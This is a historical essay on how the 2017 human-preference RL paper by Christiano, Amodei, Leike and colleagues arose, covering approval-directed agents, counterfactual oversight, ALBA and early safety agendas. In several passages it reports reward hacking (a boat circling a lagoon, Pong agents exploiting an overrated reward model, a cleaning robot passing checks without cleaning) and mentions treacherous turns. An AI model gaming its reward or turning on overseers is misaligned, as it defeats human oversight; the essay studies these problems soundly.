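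The motives do overlap. Daniel and colleagues warned in 2014 that writing reward functions by hand "often leads to undesired emergent behavior", a description that fits the boat circling in its lagoon. So people who worried about very capable AI were not the only ones concerned about misspecified rewards. Daniel and colleagues, however, were trying to get a robot to grasp objects. Their warning explains why a roboticist would want to learn rewards from people, but not why safety researchers at two companies would make it a joint project.

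The timing doesn't show whether the 2017 work grew out of the academic research either. The idea had been available since 2011, and deep reinforcement learning had mastered many Atari games by 2015, so by then any well-equipped laboratory could have combined the two. The resemblance between the algorithms is also weaker evidence of descent than it looks, because according to the survey, two groups arrived at preference-based reinforcement learning independently and published in the same year. This suggests that the idea comes naturally to anyone who has trouble writing a reward function. Christiano himself sketched a similar scheme in 2015 while asking how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves.

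## The view that it grew from Christiano's proposals on human approval

When the 2017 paper appeared, its first author, Paul Christiano, had been writing for more than two years about how to train machines on human judgment. He spent much of that time at the University of California, Berkeley, and published his ideas on a blog about what he called AI control. He used the term to mean roughly what researchers now call alignment, which he defines in *AI alignment topics* as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". Many researchers now use "AI control" more narrowly, for ways of preventing harm from a system that may not be aligned.

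The index of *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists 41 posts. Some are thought experiments about machines far more capable than people, while others are about what a programmer could build with existing methods. The case for tracing the 2017 paper to this blog is that the posts explain why someone worried about AI would want human feedback to be cheap, and that one of them outlines most of the method.

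### An agent that asks what its overseer would approve of

The founding idea is in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, which Christiano wrote in 2014. (Arbital was a website for explanatory articles that also carried the blog.) Most thinking about AI safety, Christiano observed, assumed that capable machines would pursue goals and asked how to make those goals agreeable. He proposed an agent that works differently. Before acting, it estimates how highly a particular person, the overseer, would rate each possible action after considering it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating:

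chosen action = the action a with the largest E[rating of a]

Christiano illustrated the difference with chess. A program with the goal of winning plays the move most likely to win, whether or not anyone understands it. An approval-directed program plays the move its overseer would think best. The quality of its play therefore depends on whichever is weaker, the program or the overseer, because a move has to look good to both.

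Such an agent can still be useful because the ratings are mostly hypothetical. The agent predicts them, so one person can oversee many agents at once. The imagined overseer can also use computers, assistants or earlier approval-directed agents, and can spend hours on a decision that the agent makes in a fraction of a second. The overseer can rate small steps, such as each of a chess program's choices about which lines of play to examine, instead of its final move. Christiano thought a system built from many such choices could be much smarter than the person overseeing it.

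Christiano expected approval direction to be safer. A sophisticated agent given the wrong goal may never correct the mistake and has a motive to hide it. An approval-directed agent is not committed to a fixed goal, and will look for flaws in its own design if the overseer wants it to. Small mistakes should also do less damage. For example, if the overseer is apathetic and judges actions superficially, the agent behaves half-heartedly, and somebody soon notices. The overseer also has to judge only the next action, whereas a person who specifies a goal for a very powerful agent may in effect have to judge the entire future. People could therefore start with simple agents and ordinary overseers and improve both together.

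### Christiano's replies to objections

One objection is that the agent may still need goals. To predict what the overseer will approve of, it has to decide which calculations to perform, and it might choose them with the goal of predicting accurately. Christiano replied that these internal decisions could be approval-directed too, so that the agent performs a calculation because the overseer would rate that step highly. This can't continue forever, since checking for approval is itself a calculation. But he argued that at the lowest level, goal-directed programs also just follow instructions that a programmer chose. He still considered this the most important open question.

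Christiano also proposed that the ratings reflect the stakes, because ratings that only identify the best action can lead an agent to take dangerous risks. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer always rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead rates a collapse 0, a safe crossing 1 and waiting 0.995, driving still has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent waits.

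Data is another difficulty, because there are far more records of what causes what than of what a given person approves of. Christiano thought ordinary machine learning techniques could deal with this, and gave an example from his own programming. He had written a function that used a crude rule to choose between two methods at each step of an optimisation. He could instead have labelled some cases with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The program could then have used the model to choose between the methods and to decide when to ask him for more labels. This example already has a learned model of one person's judgment and a program that asks that person questions when it needs to.

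The objection most relevant to the 2017 work is Christiano's doubt, in 2014, that anyone could get an approval-directed agent by searching through candidate agents and keeping those that tested well. He wrote that an agent that earned high approval in tests might be pursuing something else, just as people don't reliably maximise their reproductive fitness even though evolution selected them for it. Deep reinforcement learning is a search of this kind, since it adjusts a neural network according to how well its behaviour scores. Christiano, who led the 2017 project, later came to think that such training could probably produce approval-directed agents.

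When Christiano made a similar argument for a broader family of "act-based" agents, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected to his optimism about robustness. According to a comment by Christiano on Arbital, the objection was about how a predictor of human judgment would generalise. The 2017 team met a simple version of this problem when reward models trained only on early clips led Pong agents to rally endlessly.

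### Consulting a person rarely and predicting the rest

An approval-directed agent needs something concrete to predict. Christiano introduced counterfactual oversight to provide this, in the post that appears as Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it has a small chance, say 0.001 percent, of consulting a person, who can take minutes or hours to respond. Whether or not it does, it acts on its prediction of what the person would say if consulted. A system that makes a million decisions would need about ten human judgments.

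The real consultations keep the person in practice and provide data for the predictor. Christiano thought a sophisticated AI could manage with very few, because it could learn what people object to from other sources. Someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" doesn't need many examples to know that dropping them is a bad plan. A weak system would have to ask much more often, but many similar systems could share the answers.

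He then explained the idea in ordinary machine learning terms in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally label a set of examples, train a system on them and deploy it. But the world may change afterwards, or the examples may contain patterns that don't hold elsewhere. Under counterfactual oversight, people label a random sample of the cases the system meets in use, and training never stops. The system acts before anyone decides whether to label a case, so if it performs well on the labelled cases, it must also perform well on the rest.

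Christiano added that this changed his mind about human feedback. He had expected it to be unsuitable for defining correct behaviour in a sophisticated AI, and useful at best as extra information about goals defined in another way. Counterfactual oversight had largely answered the narrow form of that worry. In the 2017 method, human answers are the agent's only guide to what it should do, so Christiano, its lead author, must already have accepted that human feedback could define correct behaviour.

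The 2017 algorithm has much in common with this scheme. People judged a small sample of the agent's behaviour throughout training, and a model predicted their judgment of the rest. But the team usually chose clips on which its reward models disagreed, and so lost the guarantee that random sampling provides. It also stopped collecting judgments when training ended, whereas Christiano had wanted the checks to continue while the system was in use.

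Christiano also had money to develop the idea. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from powerful technologies, granted him $50,000 to study systems guided by what a human operator would have done if involved, according to its web page *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023). In the project summary, Christiano warned that the system might predict the operator wrongly, and that the operator might have to oversee work too complex to understand unaided. He promised to design "concrete mechanisms". The 2017 experiments address the first problem but barely touch the second, since anyone can see whether a simulated robot is walking.

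### A version that could be programmed

In Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano described a design that he said someone could program immediately. It uses two learning systems. The first proposes an action, and 99 percent of the time the program carries it out. In the remaining 1 percent, the second system may challenge the proposal. If it does, a human operator gives the first system +1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal was good, and the second +1 or −1 depending on whether the challenge was justified. The operator can consult other approval-directed agents before deciding. Both systems use reinforcement learning to maximize their scores.

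This resembles the 2017 method less than its date and use of reinforcement learning might suggest. The operator's score trains the system directly, without a reward model. People carefully scrutinize a few actions, with the help of machines that look for faults. The 2017 contractors had no such help and answered within seconds.

Christiano was frank about the weaknesses. The operator can judge a proposed action only if the system can explain it. It seemed much easier, for example, to train a drone on how well it flew than to have it explain to a person why a particular motor command was right. He expected that the scheme would have to change radically to work, perhaps until nothing of the original remained. But he thought trying it with existing technology would be informative, and said this would probably be his focus in the immediate future.

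In *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, on Arbital, Christiano explained why he started from existing technology. Many AI researchers expected future systems to form human-like concepts without being taught, which would make it easy to tell them what to do. Christiano considered this a reasonable hypothesis but not safe to rely on. He recommended assuming only that developers could train a system on tasks where they could give feedback on its performance. Researchers could experiment with such systems right away, and the results would be especially useful if powerful AI came early. He wrote that very few people had thought seriously about how to control AI if reinforcement learning remained as dominant as it was then.

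This helps explain why someone focused on superhuman machines would spend time on Atari games. It is better evidence of motive than the 2017 paper's introduction, because Christiano wrote it before there were any results to justify.

### "Efficient feedback"

The closest match to the 2017 algorithm is in *Efficient feedback*, a post on Arbital that Christiano probably wrote in 2015. Arbital's copy has no date, but the post refers to counterfactual oversight, so it is later than the posts that introduced that idea.

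Christiano begins with the effort that human judgment requires. People can label a collection of photographs once, and any number of image classifiers can learn from it. Judgments of a system's own output can't be reused this way, because two systems will answer the same question differently, and a single system's answers will change as it improves. People therefore have to keep supplying new judgments.

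His running example is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. Developers would usually collect answers written by people and train the program to reproduce them. Christiano saw several drawbacks:

- any answer that differs from the human one counts as worthless, even if it is good;
- the program learns to answer as a person would, so it doesn't learn to admit ignorance where a person would know, or to do better than people on questions it finds easy;
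- in a real conversation, users may react to the program's mistakes in ways that never occur in the training data.

If people scored the program's answers instead, all of these problems would shrink, but the program would need a great many scores.

Christiano's main suggestion was to train an evaluator to predict the human ratings and to use its predictions to train the question-answering program, "with these two training processes proceeding in parallel". He called this approach very straightforward in some sense, but suspected that making it work well would be difficult and informative.

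Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should learn scores or comparisons, but he saw an advantage in comparisons, which remain valid as standards rise. A rambling but correct answer might earn 7 out of 10 at the start, when most answers are nonsense, but only 4 a month later, when most are clear. An evaluator trained on both scores would have contradictory data. But at both times, people would prefer the rambling answer to nonsense and a clear answer to the rambling one.

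He also suggested two other ways to save effort, active learning and semi-supervised learning, both standard research topics. In active learning, the program picks the cases likely to be most informative and people judge them. In semi-supervised learning, the program combines a few human judgments with plenty of other data. The table compares these points with the 2017 design.

| Question | *Efficient feedback* | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
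|---|---|---|
| What stands in for the person? | An evaluator that predicts ratings | A reward model that predicts choices |
| When does it learn? | In parallel with the system it trains | In parallel with the policy |
| Scores or comparisons? | Undecided, with an argument for comparisons | Comparisons, tested against scores |
| Why comparisons? | Standards rise as the system improves | People give them more consistently |
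| Which cases do people judge? | The most informative | Those on which three networks disagree |
| What do people judge? | Answers to questions | Clips of one to two seconds |
| How do judgments become numbers? | Left open | The Bradley–Terry formula |
| What is the test case? | Question answering, explanations, imitation | Atari games and simulated robots |

The match is close in the first two rows, which are the core of the algorithm. Christiano also began from the problem that a learning system keeps producing behaviour nobody has judged yet, and he argued that feedback therefore can't all come at the start. The 2017 team later demonstrated this problem by experiment.

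The reasons for using comparisons differ, however. Christiano's earlier argument from rising standards doesn't appear in the 2017 paper, where he and his colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because people found it easier to be consistent when making them. Either the team learned this from trying both methods, or the earlier argument had come to seem less important. Rising standards would have mattered little in these experiments anyway, since a robot that falls over is as bad at the end of training as at the beginning.

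The two texts also give similar reasons for making human feedback cheaper. Christiano wrote in *Efficient feedback* that more human interaction is generally better for control, but that its expense puts such methods at a disadvantage. The expense was also holding back research, because nobody could afford to try the more ambitious proposals. The abstract of the 2017 paper presents the main result in similar terms, saying that the method "reduces the cost of human oversight far enough" for practical use with the best reinforcement learning systems. A roboticist would value a thousandfold saving just as much, but would be less likely to call it a saving on oversight. The paper also calls the person who answers the questions a "human overseer", the word Christiano had used since 2014, while the academic papers mostly refer to experts and users.

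In *Efficient feedback*, Christiano doesn't suggest showing people short clips of behaviour, gives no formula and proposes no experiments on games or robots. He also doesn't mention preference-based reinforcement learning, although Akrour's and Daniel's groups had both published closely related methods by 2014. When he compares his proposal with existing research, he discusses active and semi-supervised learning, and the one paper he names is a 2010 study of imitation by Ross and Bagnell.

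*Efficient feedback* was therefore not the first description of the method, but it shows that the future lead author had the central idea, for his own reasons, about two years before the paper. He may have known the academic work and thought it unnecessary to mention, but the simpler explanation is that he hadn't come across it. If he had, he would hardly have written that he expected the approach to be challenging without saying that others had made it work on small problems.

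Christiano's example is also closer to what RLHF later became than the 2017 experiments are. He described a program that answers questions in ordinary language and is trained by an evaluator that predicts people's ratings, which fairly describes the systems that followed five years after the experiments. From the perspective of *Efficient feedback*, the Atari games were a departure from this goal into a field where reinforcement learning already worked well.

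### From a missing reward to a reward function

In a 2016 post called "Semi-supervised reinforcement learning", Christiano restated the problem in a form that machine learning researchers could work on. The agent sees its reward on only a small share of its attempts but aims to do well on all of them. If it plays a thousand games and learns the score of ten, it has to work out from those ten what a good game looks like. The rare scores stand for human judgments, which are too expensive to collect every time.

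In June, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano helped to write, brought the problem to a wider audience. One of its five research problems was scalable oversight, or what to do when checking the true objective often would take too many resources. That December, Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents that could measure their reward in some settings but had to keep learning in others where they couldn't. A review of recent work on the Future of Life Institute's website described their method as the first tractable algorithm for semi-supervised reinforcement learning and as addressing scalable oversight.

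The 2017 method also fits the description of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, since its reward model predicts the judgments that people had no time to give. Christiano and colleagues don't use the term for their algorithm, but they cite Finn's paper as one of several recent efforts to scale reward learning up to large neural networks. In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, however, the reward already exists as a number and is hidden most of the time, whereas the 2017 team had only people's choices and had to construct a reward that would explain them.

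Christiano's most ambitious proposal of 2016 was ALBA, a procedure for training agents more capable than their human teachers without losing the teachers' guidance. A person first trains a weak agent, then works with many copies of it and takes much longer over each decision, so that together they judge better than the person or the agent could alone. This team trains a stronger agent, the person works with copies of that one, and the cycle repeats. Each round needs a way to turn the team's slow, careful judgment into a reward for training a faster agent.

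*ALBA: can you be “aligned” at increased “capacity”?* accepts the proposal as good in practice but disputes the concept behind it. It argues that it makes little sense to call an agent aligned without saying how capable it is, even if its reward function matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances. This objection applies to ALBA's repeated rounds, but much less to the first, in which a person trains an agent weaker than themselves. The 2017 experiments went no further than that first round.

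Christiano presented the plan in January 2017, five months before the paper appeared. In his slides, *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), he calls it "bootstrapping reward functions for RL" and names producing the reward function as the key challenge. In the first step, an expert trains a weak reinforcement learning agent, which he says can be done through imitation learning, expert feedback or inverse reinforcement learning. He lists robust learning and semi-supervised learning among the unsolved problems. He also refers to a public code repository for ALBA, which has a function called "hopefully_aligned_agent" that takes an expert as its input.

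The 2017 paper carries out the first step using expert feedback. The other two options were imitation and inverse reinforcement learning. Imitation was no use for behaviour that people can't demonstrate, and Christiano had already doubted in *Learn policies or goals?* that inverse reinforcement learning would scale easily to very intelligent agents.

In the slides, Christiano also set a standard for success, which was that every kind of AI that works should have an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient and stays so as the technology improves. If the aligned version is much less efficient, developers have an incentive to skimp on alignment. The 2017 experiments fit this standard, since they measured how much performance ordinary reinforcement learning lost when human feedback replaced the programmed reward. Any machine learning researcher might have chosen the same baseline, so the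 design alone is weak evidence that the work grew from Christiano's proposals. But Christiano and colleagues end the paper with the same ambition as the slides, hoping to make learning from human preferences no more difficult than learning from a programmed reward, so that developers can use powerful systems to serve complex human values.

By March 2017 Christiano was prioritizing a practical implementation of his ideas over further conceptual work. He thought there was perhaps a 50 percent chance that the basic strategy could eventually train harmless agents as capable as the best agents produced by the same kind of reinforcement learning. He now expected to learn more from seeing what worked in practice, which had not been his view three years earlier.

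### Is the 2017 agent approval-directed?

An approval-directed agent and the 2017 agent both depend on predictions of human judgment. The approval-directed agent takes the action with the highest predicted rating, whereas the 2017 agent maximises total predicted reward over time.

The 2017 method uses reinforcement learning to account for an action's later consequences, while approval direction relies on the overseer to foresee them. Suppose one move in a game brings a predicted reward of 2 immediately and nothing afterwards, while another brings nothing immediately but 3 at each of the next two steps. The 2017 agent learns to prefer the second move because its total reward is 6 rather than 2. An approval-directed agent chooses the second move only if it expects the overseer to rate the move itself more highly, and the overseer will do so only if they can see where it leads.

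The instructions people were given confirm the difference. In Christiano's 2014 proposal, the overseer should rate an action more highly if they expect it to have better consequences, and may think about it for hours. The 2017 contractors had to judge only what they saw in the clip. If they had also given credit for what was likely to happen next, the algorithm would have counted the same future success twice, once in their answers and again when it summed the rewards.

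By this test, TAMER, the 2009 method, comes closer to approval direction. It takes the action with the highest predicted approval, which is almost the rule Christiano proposed five years later. It lacks the helpers and the long, imagined deliberation in his proposal, but it relies on the trainer's foresight in the same way.

The change from single actions to sums made the 2017 results possible. People can recognise a backflip when they see one, but nobody watching the Hopper robot could say which force on which joint would be best for a backflip a second later, just as nobody could judge a drone's motor commands one at a time. The 2017 team explicitly targeted tasks like this, where a person can recognise good behaviour but can't produce it. An agent limited to actions that its overseer could endorse in advance would have learned very little about such tasks.

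The 2017 work also gave up some of the safety that Christiano had claimed for approval direction. He expected an agent with a careless overseer to be lazy, because it would take the actions that a careless person would approve. An agent that maximises a learned reward over many steps will instead seek out whatever the reward model overrates, which is how the Pong agents came to play endless rallies. Christiano acknowledged in 2014 that an approval-directed agent might also find actions its overseer rates highly only because the overseer misunderstands them. But planning over many steps gives an agent many more ways to reach such a mistake.

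One of the claimed benefits does carry over, because the people overseeing an agent in the 2017 work never commit to a final statement of the goal. When the agent does something unforeseen, they can judge it then, and their judgments change the reward model. This is close to what Christiano meant by avoiding lock-in, though it lasts only as long as people keep answering questions.

Christiano had moved away from evaluating single actions by the time the project began. In his 2016 writing on reward design, the overseer evaluates a record of a whole episode of behaviour, or compares it with another, and the agent learns to earn good evaluations. The method in the 2017 paper is close to this. For his question-answering program, the distinction between single actions and whole episodes hardly matters, because the whole answer can count as one action. A person who rates the answer has seen everything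 the program did, and choosing the answer with the highest predicted rating is the same as maximising the reward.

The 2017 agent is therefore not approval-directed in the 2014 sense, and the paper did not implement that proposal. The ideas developed from wanting people's judgment to define good behaviour, to counterfactual oversight, to a learned evaluator that makes this practical. The evidence that the motive came from Christiano's proposals is strong, since he stated it repeatedly before the project and then led the work. The evidence that the outline of the algorithm came from them is good but circumstantial, because the 2017 paper cites none of these posts and the same outline was already in print elsewhere. Christiano was also one of six authors, and his posts don't explain why researchers at DeepMind wanted to build the same thing.

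## How the authors say the joint project began

The fullest account of how the project started is a short history in Christiano's *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), in which he defends the work he did on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. By January 2023, ChatGPT had made the method famous, and some people who worried about AI risk thought the research had done more harm than good because it made AI systems more useful and so drew more money into building them.

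### Christiano's recollection

Christiano begins with views he says he held in 2015 and hadn't changed since. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems. Developers would then train the system to take actions that people rated highly. He contrasts this with trying to write human values as a formula or define some general safe property, such as having little impact on the world.

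Christiano expected simple versions of this approach to run into trouble. People may not be able to tell whether the consequences of an action are good. A system might also behave well until it could do serious damage, and then act too quickly for anyone to stop it, which safety researchers call a treacherous turn. He had long been interested in two possible remedies. In iterated amplification, a person judges with the help of AI systems, as in his ALBA proposal, so that the judgments can keep up with the system being trained. In adversarial training, developers look for situations where a system would behave badly and train it on those. Both remedies still involve learning from expensive feedback.

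Christiano says that before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it was impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. Their objections were mundane, so they weren't interested in the deeper difficulties. He also couldn't test his remedies, because nobody had built the basic method they were supposed to improve. He says he worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

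If that was the purpose, the researchers first had to establish how much feedback the method needed. Christiano argues in the same post that much of the earlier alignment research was necessary only if learning from human feedback required an unreasonable number of judgments. This helps explain why a paper about Atari games includes an estimate of the cost of five hours of a contractor's time.

Christiano dates his first post on the topic to 2015 but doesn't give its title in the text. It is most likely *Efficient feedback*, the Arbital post that proposes training an evaluator alongside the system it evaluates. This is a guess based on the post's content, and one of his posts on counterfactual oversight would also fit.

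Christiano says he started full-time at OpenAI in 2017, and he was introduced on the podcast AXRP (2021) as having gone there after finishing a PhD in learning theory in 2017. He and his colleagues posted the paper on 12 June that year. If the experiments began only after he started full-time, the team designed the algorithm, ran it on fifteen tasks and wrote up the results in less than six months.

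### Real people instead of simulated ones

Christiano originally considered using only synthetic feedback, with a program answering the questions according to a known rule, to show that an agent could learn from a practical number of answers. His manager, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that using real people straight away would be more compelling.

The synthetic version would have partly addressed the objection about cost by showing how many answers an agent needs. But a sceptic could have replied that people are less consistent than programs, and that nobody knew how much this would matter.

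By Christiano's account, the idea of using real people came from Amodei, and it is one of the clearest differences between the 2017 paper and earlier academic work. The results suggest that Amodei was right, because a purely synthetic project would have missed both the failure of human answers on Qbert and their success with the Ant robot.

Christiano meant to move on to language almost at once. He hoped to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018 and to have a first prototype of amplification around the end of that year. He now says both estimates were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. In mid-2017 his colleague Alec Radford helped him try the method on LSTMs, an older type of neural network for text, but the results weren't promising enough to pursue. Geoffrey Irving, who joined OpenAI at about the same time, wanted to start with RLHF and then go beyond it with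 debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. The larger team he started in 2018 finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

These plans support Christiano's claim that the Atari and robot experiments were a first step towards something else. They also make it less surprising that *Efficient feedback* used a question-answering program as its example. He seems to have had language in mind before and after the 2017 experiments.

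### Amodei and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

Amodei gave his account much closer to the events, in an interview about three weeks after the paper came out, for the podcast of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (Wiblin, 2017, *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*). He had trained as a physicist and worked on speech recognition at Baidu before moving to Google and then, in about July 2016, to OpenAI.

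He told Wiblin that he had known about the AI safety community for some time but was unhappy with how its members framed the problem. They talked about utility functions and incentives at a very abstract level, and he couldn't see what anyone was supposed to do about it. Machine learning researchers mostly thought that AI safety was about machines rising up against their creators.

Amodei's own concern came from speech recognition. If developers train a system on 10,000 hours of American speech, it understands Americans perfectly but does terribly with British or Indian speakers, and the developers get no warning. He wanted general principles for preventing such failures, so that engineers wouldn't have to deal with them separately in every drone and self-driving car.

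Amodei and five other researchers, including Christiano, wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 to set out a research agenda. Amodei described its strategy as building a "short term bridge" to a distant problem. Because no machine with general human-level intelligence existed to experiment on, researchers would look for a similar problem in a system they could already test.

The paper's section on scalable oversight illustrates this with a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would aim for a result that its user would be happy with after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody has time to do that after every training attempt, so developers have to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. A robot trained on those checks may learn to pass them without cleaning properly.

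Amodei and his co-authors suggested studying a simplified version of the problem in which the agent sees its reward only occasionally. One approach they listed was to train a model to predict the reward and use its predictions wherever the true reward was missing. Another was to let the agent query the reward in the cases that mattered most. The 2017 algorithm does both, but uses human comparisons in place of the missing reward.

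This is the clearest published link between the safety agenda and the algorithm, but it isn't independent of Christiano's blog, where he had described the same simplified problem that year. The two sources therefore reflect one line of thought, which reached a larger audience through the paper.

Amodei told Wiblin that the 2017 paper dealt with scalable oversight and with reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend. His example of reward hacking, the boat that circles in a lagoon, came from Universe, an OpenAI project that let agents play thousands of browser games. Amodei had worked on Universe partly because he saw it as a way to study safety problems, for instance by training an agent on one racing game and seeing how it misbehaved in another.

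He also made his own case against hand-written rewards. Checking whether somebody has won at chess is easy, but a good personal assistant should make someone's life easier without passing their private information to their boss, and should meet countless other conditions like that one. A programmer who tries to write them all down will probably make a mistake, and a short reward function can't hold enough information to express the goal.

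### A demonstration for sceptical colleagues

OpenAI had about 55 employees at the time, and its safety team consisted of Amodei and Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei said most of his colleagues took safety seriously as a long-term question, but many doubted that anyone could work on it yet. He was trying to change their minds, first with "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and then with the paper on human preferences.

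Some colleagues told Amodei that they now understood what he meant by safety work. Others saw an ordinary machine learning paper and didn't understand how it related to very capable AI. Amodei admitted that the second group might turn out to be right, and said he would be happy enough with that outcome.

Wiblin's interview therefore supports Christiano's later claim that the project was partly meant to persuade people. Christiano remembers researchers who thought human feedback was too expensive, while Amodei remembers colleagues who thought it was too early for practical safety research of any kind. A working system was a good answer to both doubts, and Amodei's preference for real people makes particular sense if he had a sceptical audience in mind.

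In a 2017 forum discussion, one reader admired the paper but complained about the "neural network black magic", meaning the long list of settings that the team had apparently chosen without any theory. Christiano replied that the goal was to turn AI that works into AI that works and also does what people want. The team could copy the settings from the AI that already worked.

Amodei agreed, writing that their "explicit methodology" was to take a typical reinforcement learning system and add feedback, changing as little else as possible. The only other changes were the extra encouragement to explore and a few settings specific to the reward model.

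This is the most direct explanation either man has given of how they designed the algorithm. They deliberately took half of it from existing deep reinforcement learning, which fits the standard of near-equal efficiency in Christiano's slides from January 2017. Neither man explained where the other half came from, including how the team settled on comparisons, short clips and the formula that turns choices into rewards.

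After co-founding the AI company Anthropic, Amodei again connected the two papers in an interview with the Future of Life Institute. He named "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the 2017 work as examples of the experimental approach to safety that he and his co-founders shared.

### Why DeepMind took part

Christiano's and Amodei's accounts explain why OpenAI wanted the project. The main source for DeepMind's side is Jan Leike, who came to the project as a theorist. He described his career in an interview with Wiblin and Harris (2018), *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*. The interview appeared in March 2018 but probably took place several months earlier, since Leike describes the June 2017 paper as one he and his colleagues had just released.

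Leike studied mathematics and computer science in Freiburg, then did a PhD at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, who is known for a mathematical theory of ideally intelligent agents. He moved to the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford because he wanted to continue with theory. After about six months he left for DeepMind because he had decided that experiments were more valuable. He explained that few people were doing experimental work on AI safety and that it seemed an easier way to make progress. DeepMind was just building up its safety team, and all three founders interviewed him, including Shane Legg, who became a co-author of the 2017 paper.

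According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike worked at DeepMind for four years, until early 2021. He must therefore have arrived around the end of 2016, so the work with OpenAI was one of his first projects there. He spent those years on RLHF and on recursive reward modelling, in which people use agents they have already trained to help judge more capable ones. Recursive reward modelling is closely related to Christiano's amplification, so Leike too went on to build on the 2017 method. By 2023, when 80,000 Hours interviewed him again, he was head of alignment at OpenAI.

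Before the joint paper appeared, Leike had also worked with David Krueger, Owain Evans and John Salvatier on agents that must accept a penalty to see their reward. Their paper, *Active Reinforcement Learning*, is dated 2020, but they had presented the work much earlier. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) cites it as a 2016 workshop paper.

Krueger, Leike and their co-authors start from the same difficulty as the 2017 paper. For tasks such as driving through a busy city or holding a conversation, people think of what they want in terms of ideas like safety and enjoyment, which are very hard to turn into a reward function. A person could instead reward the agent's behaviour as it happens, which avoids having to assign a reward to every possible situation but can still take a lot of work. In a clinical trial, for example, each reward might depend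 on an expensive medical test. The agent should therefore choose when a reward is worth observing.

Suppose, for example, that a program can play either of two slot machines. Machine A always pays 5. Machine B pays either 8 every time or 1 every time, with equal probability, and the program can see the payout only by spending 2. If it plays B without looking, it earns 4.5 on average and learns nothing, so with one play left it should choose A. With three plays left, it should try B and look. That first play earns 2.5 on average after the fee, but the program can then use the better machine for the other two plays, earning an average of 6.5 on each. The total is 15.5, compared with 15 for playing A three times. Realistic problems soon become too complicated to solve exactly, so Krueger and his colleagues tested rules of thumb on small ones.

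The 2017 algorithm, by contrast, queries people on a fixed schedule and does not calculate whether an answer is worth obtaining. *Active Reinforcement Learning* is therefore better evidence of Leike's interests than of the algorithm's origins. That interest gave him his own reason to join a project on reducing the amount of human feedback needed. But it may not have been independent of OpenAI's interest, because "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" came out in June 2016, six months before the December workshop.

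Leike's description of the goal was close to Christiano's. He said that when people eventually build AI with general human-level abilities, they will have to decide what its objective should be, and that the 2017 method was a small step towards learning that objective from them. He imagined someone buying a household robot and teaching it what they wanted without knowing anything about reinforcement learning. He regarded choosing between two clips as a starting point, and wanted people to be able to give feedback in whatever way suited them, for example by pointing out which part of a video looked good.

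### Two announcements

Both labs introduced the work as safety research when they announced it in June 2017. In DeepMind's announcement on 12 June, Leike and colleagues wrote that one of the central questions in technical AI safety is how people can tell a system what they do and don't want it to do, and they directed readers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" for background. OpenAI's post, by Amodei, Christiano and Alex Ray, followed on 13 June and began with the idea that AI would be safer if people didn't have to write goal functions.

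Leike and colleagues also said they worked with another company because safety research should be open and collaborative, so that as many developers as possible adopt good practices. Amodei had a similar interest, and told Wiblin that his team spent some of its time on how to get AI organisations to cooperate. Both sides may therefore have valued the paper partly because it was joint. Leike said the collaboration had only just started and he hoped the two companies would work together more closely. None of these statements makes clear who first proposed the project.

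The announcements are also the main evidence for what Legg and Miljan Martic thought, since both signed DeepMind's. In 2018 they joined Leike, Krueger and two others in writing *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which turned the approach into a long-term research programme for making agents behave as their users intend. They credited their definitions of the problem to a long list of earlier work, including Christiano's writing, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and a 2015 paper by Stuart Russell and colleagues. The list shows what the DeepMind authors had read by late 2018, but not what they had in mind when the project began.

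Tom Brown's part is harder to trace. DeepMind's announcement lists him at OpenAI in June 2017, while the published version of the paper by Christiano and colleagues lists him at Google Brain, another of Google's AI groups. He didn't sign either announcement.

### How far to trust the recollections

Christiano has said far more about the project's origin than anyone else, so it is easy to see the whole project from his perspective. People also tend to remember their own ideas better than other people's. In 2023 he had another reason to emphasise safety, because his critics were accusing him of speeding up the development of dangerous AI.

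Christiano's main claims still hold up well. His blog posts show that he wanted to train AI on human judgments, and worried about the expense, long before he had a project to defend. Amodei confirmed in an interview within weeks of the paper that they wanted to win over sceptics. The story about synthetic feedback has no such support, but it's believable because Christiano credits Amodei with a better plan than his own. He is also willing to admit mistakes. In the discussion under his 2023 post, he wrote that he had wrongly expected debate and similar methods to work with language models about two orders of magnitude smaller than those they needed.

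People can simplify events when they recall them, as Amodei did in a later conversation with former colleagues. He said that "the whole reason" for building larger language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. One of the colleagues added that the safety team had also wanted to forecast AI progress so that others would take it seriously, and Amodei agreed.

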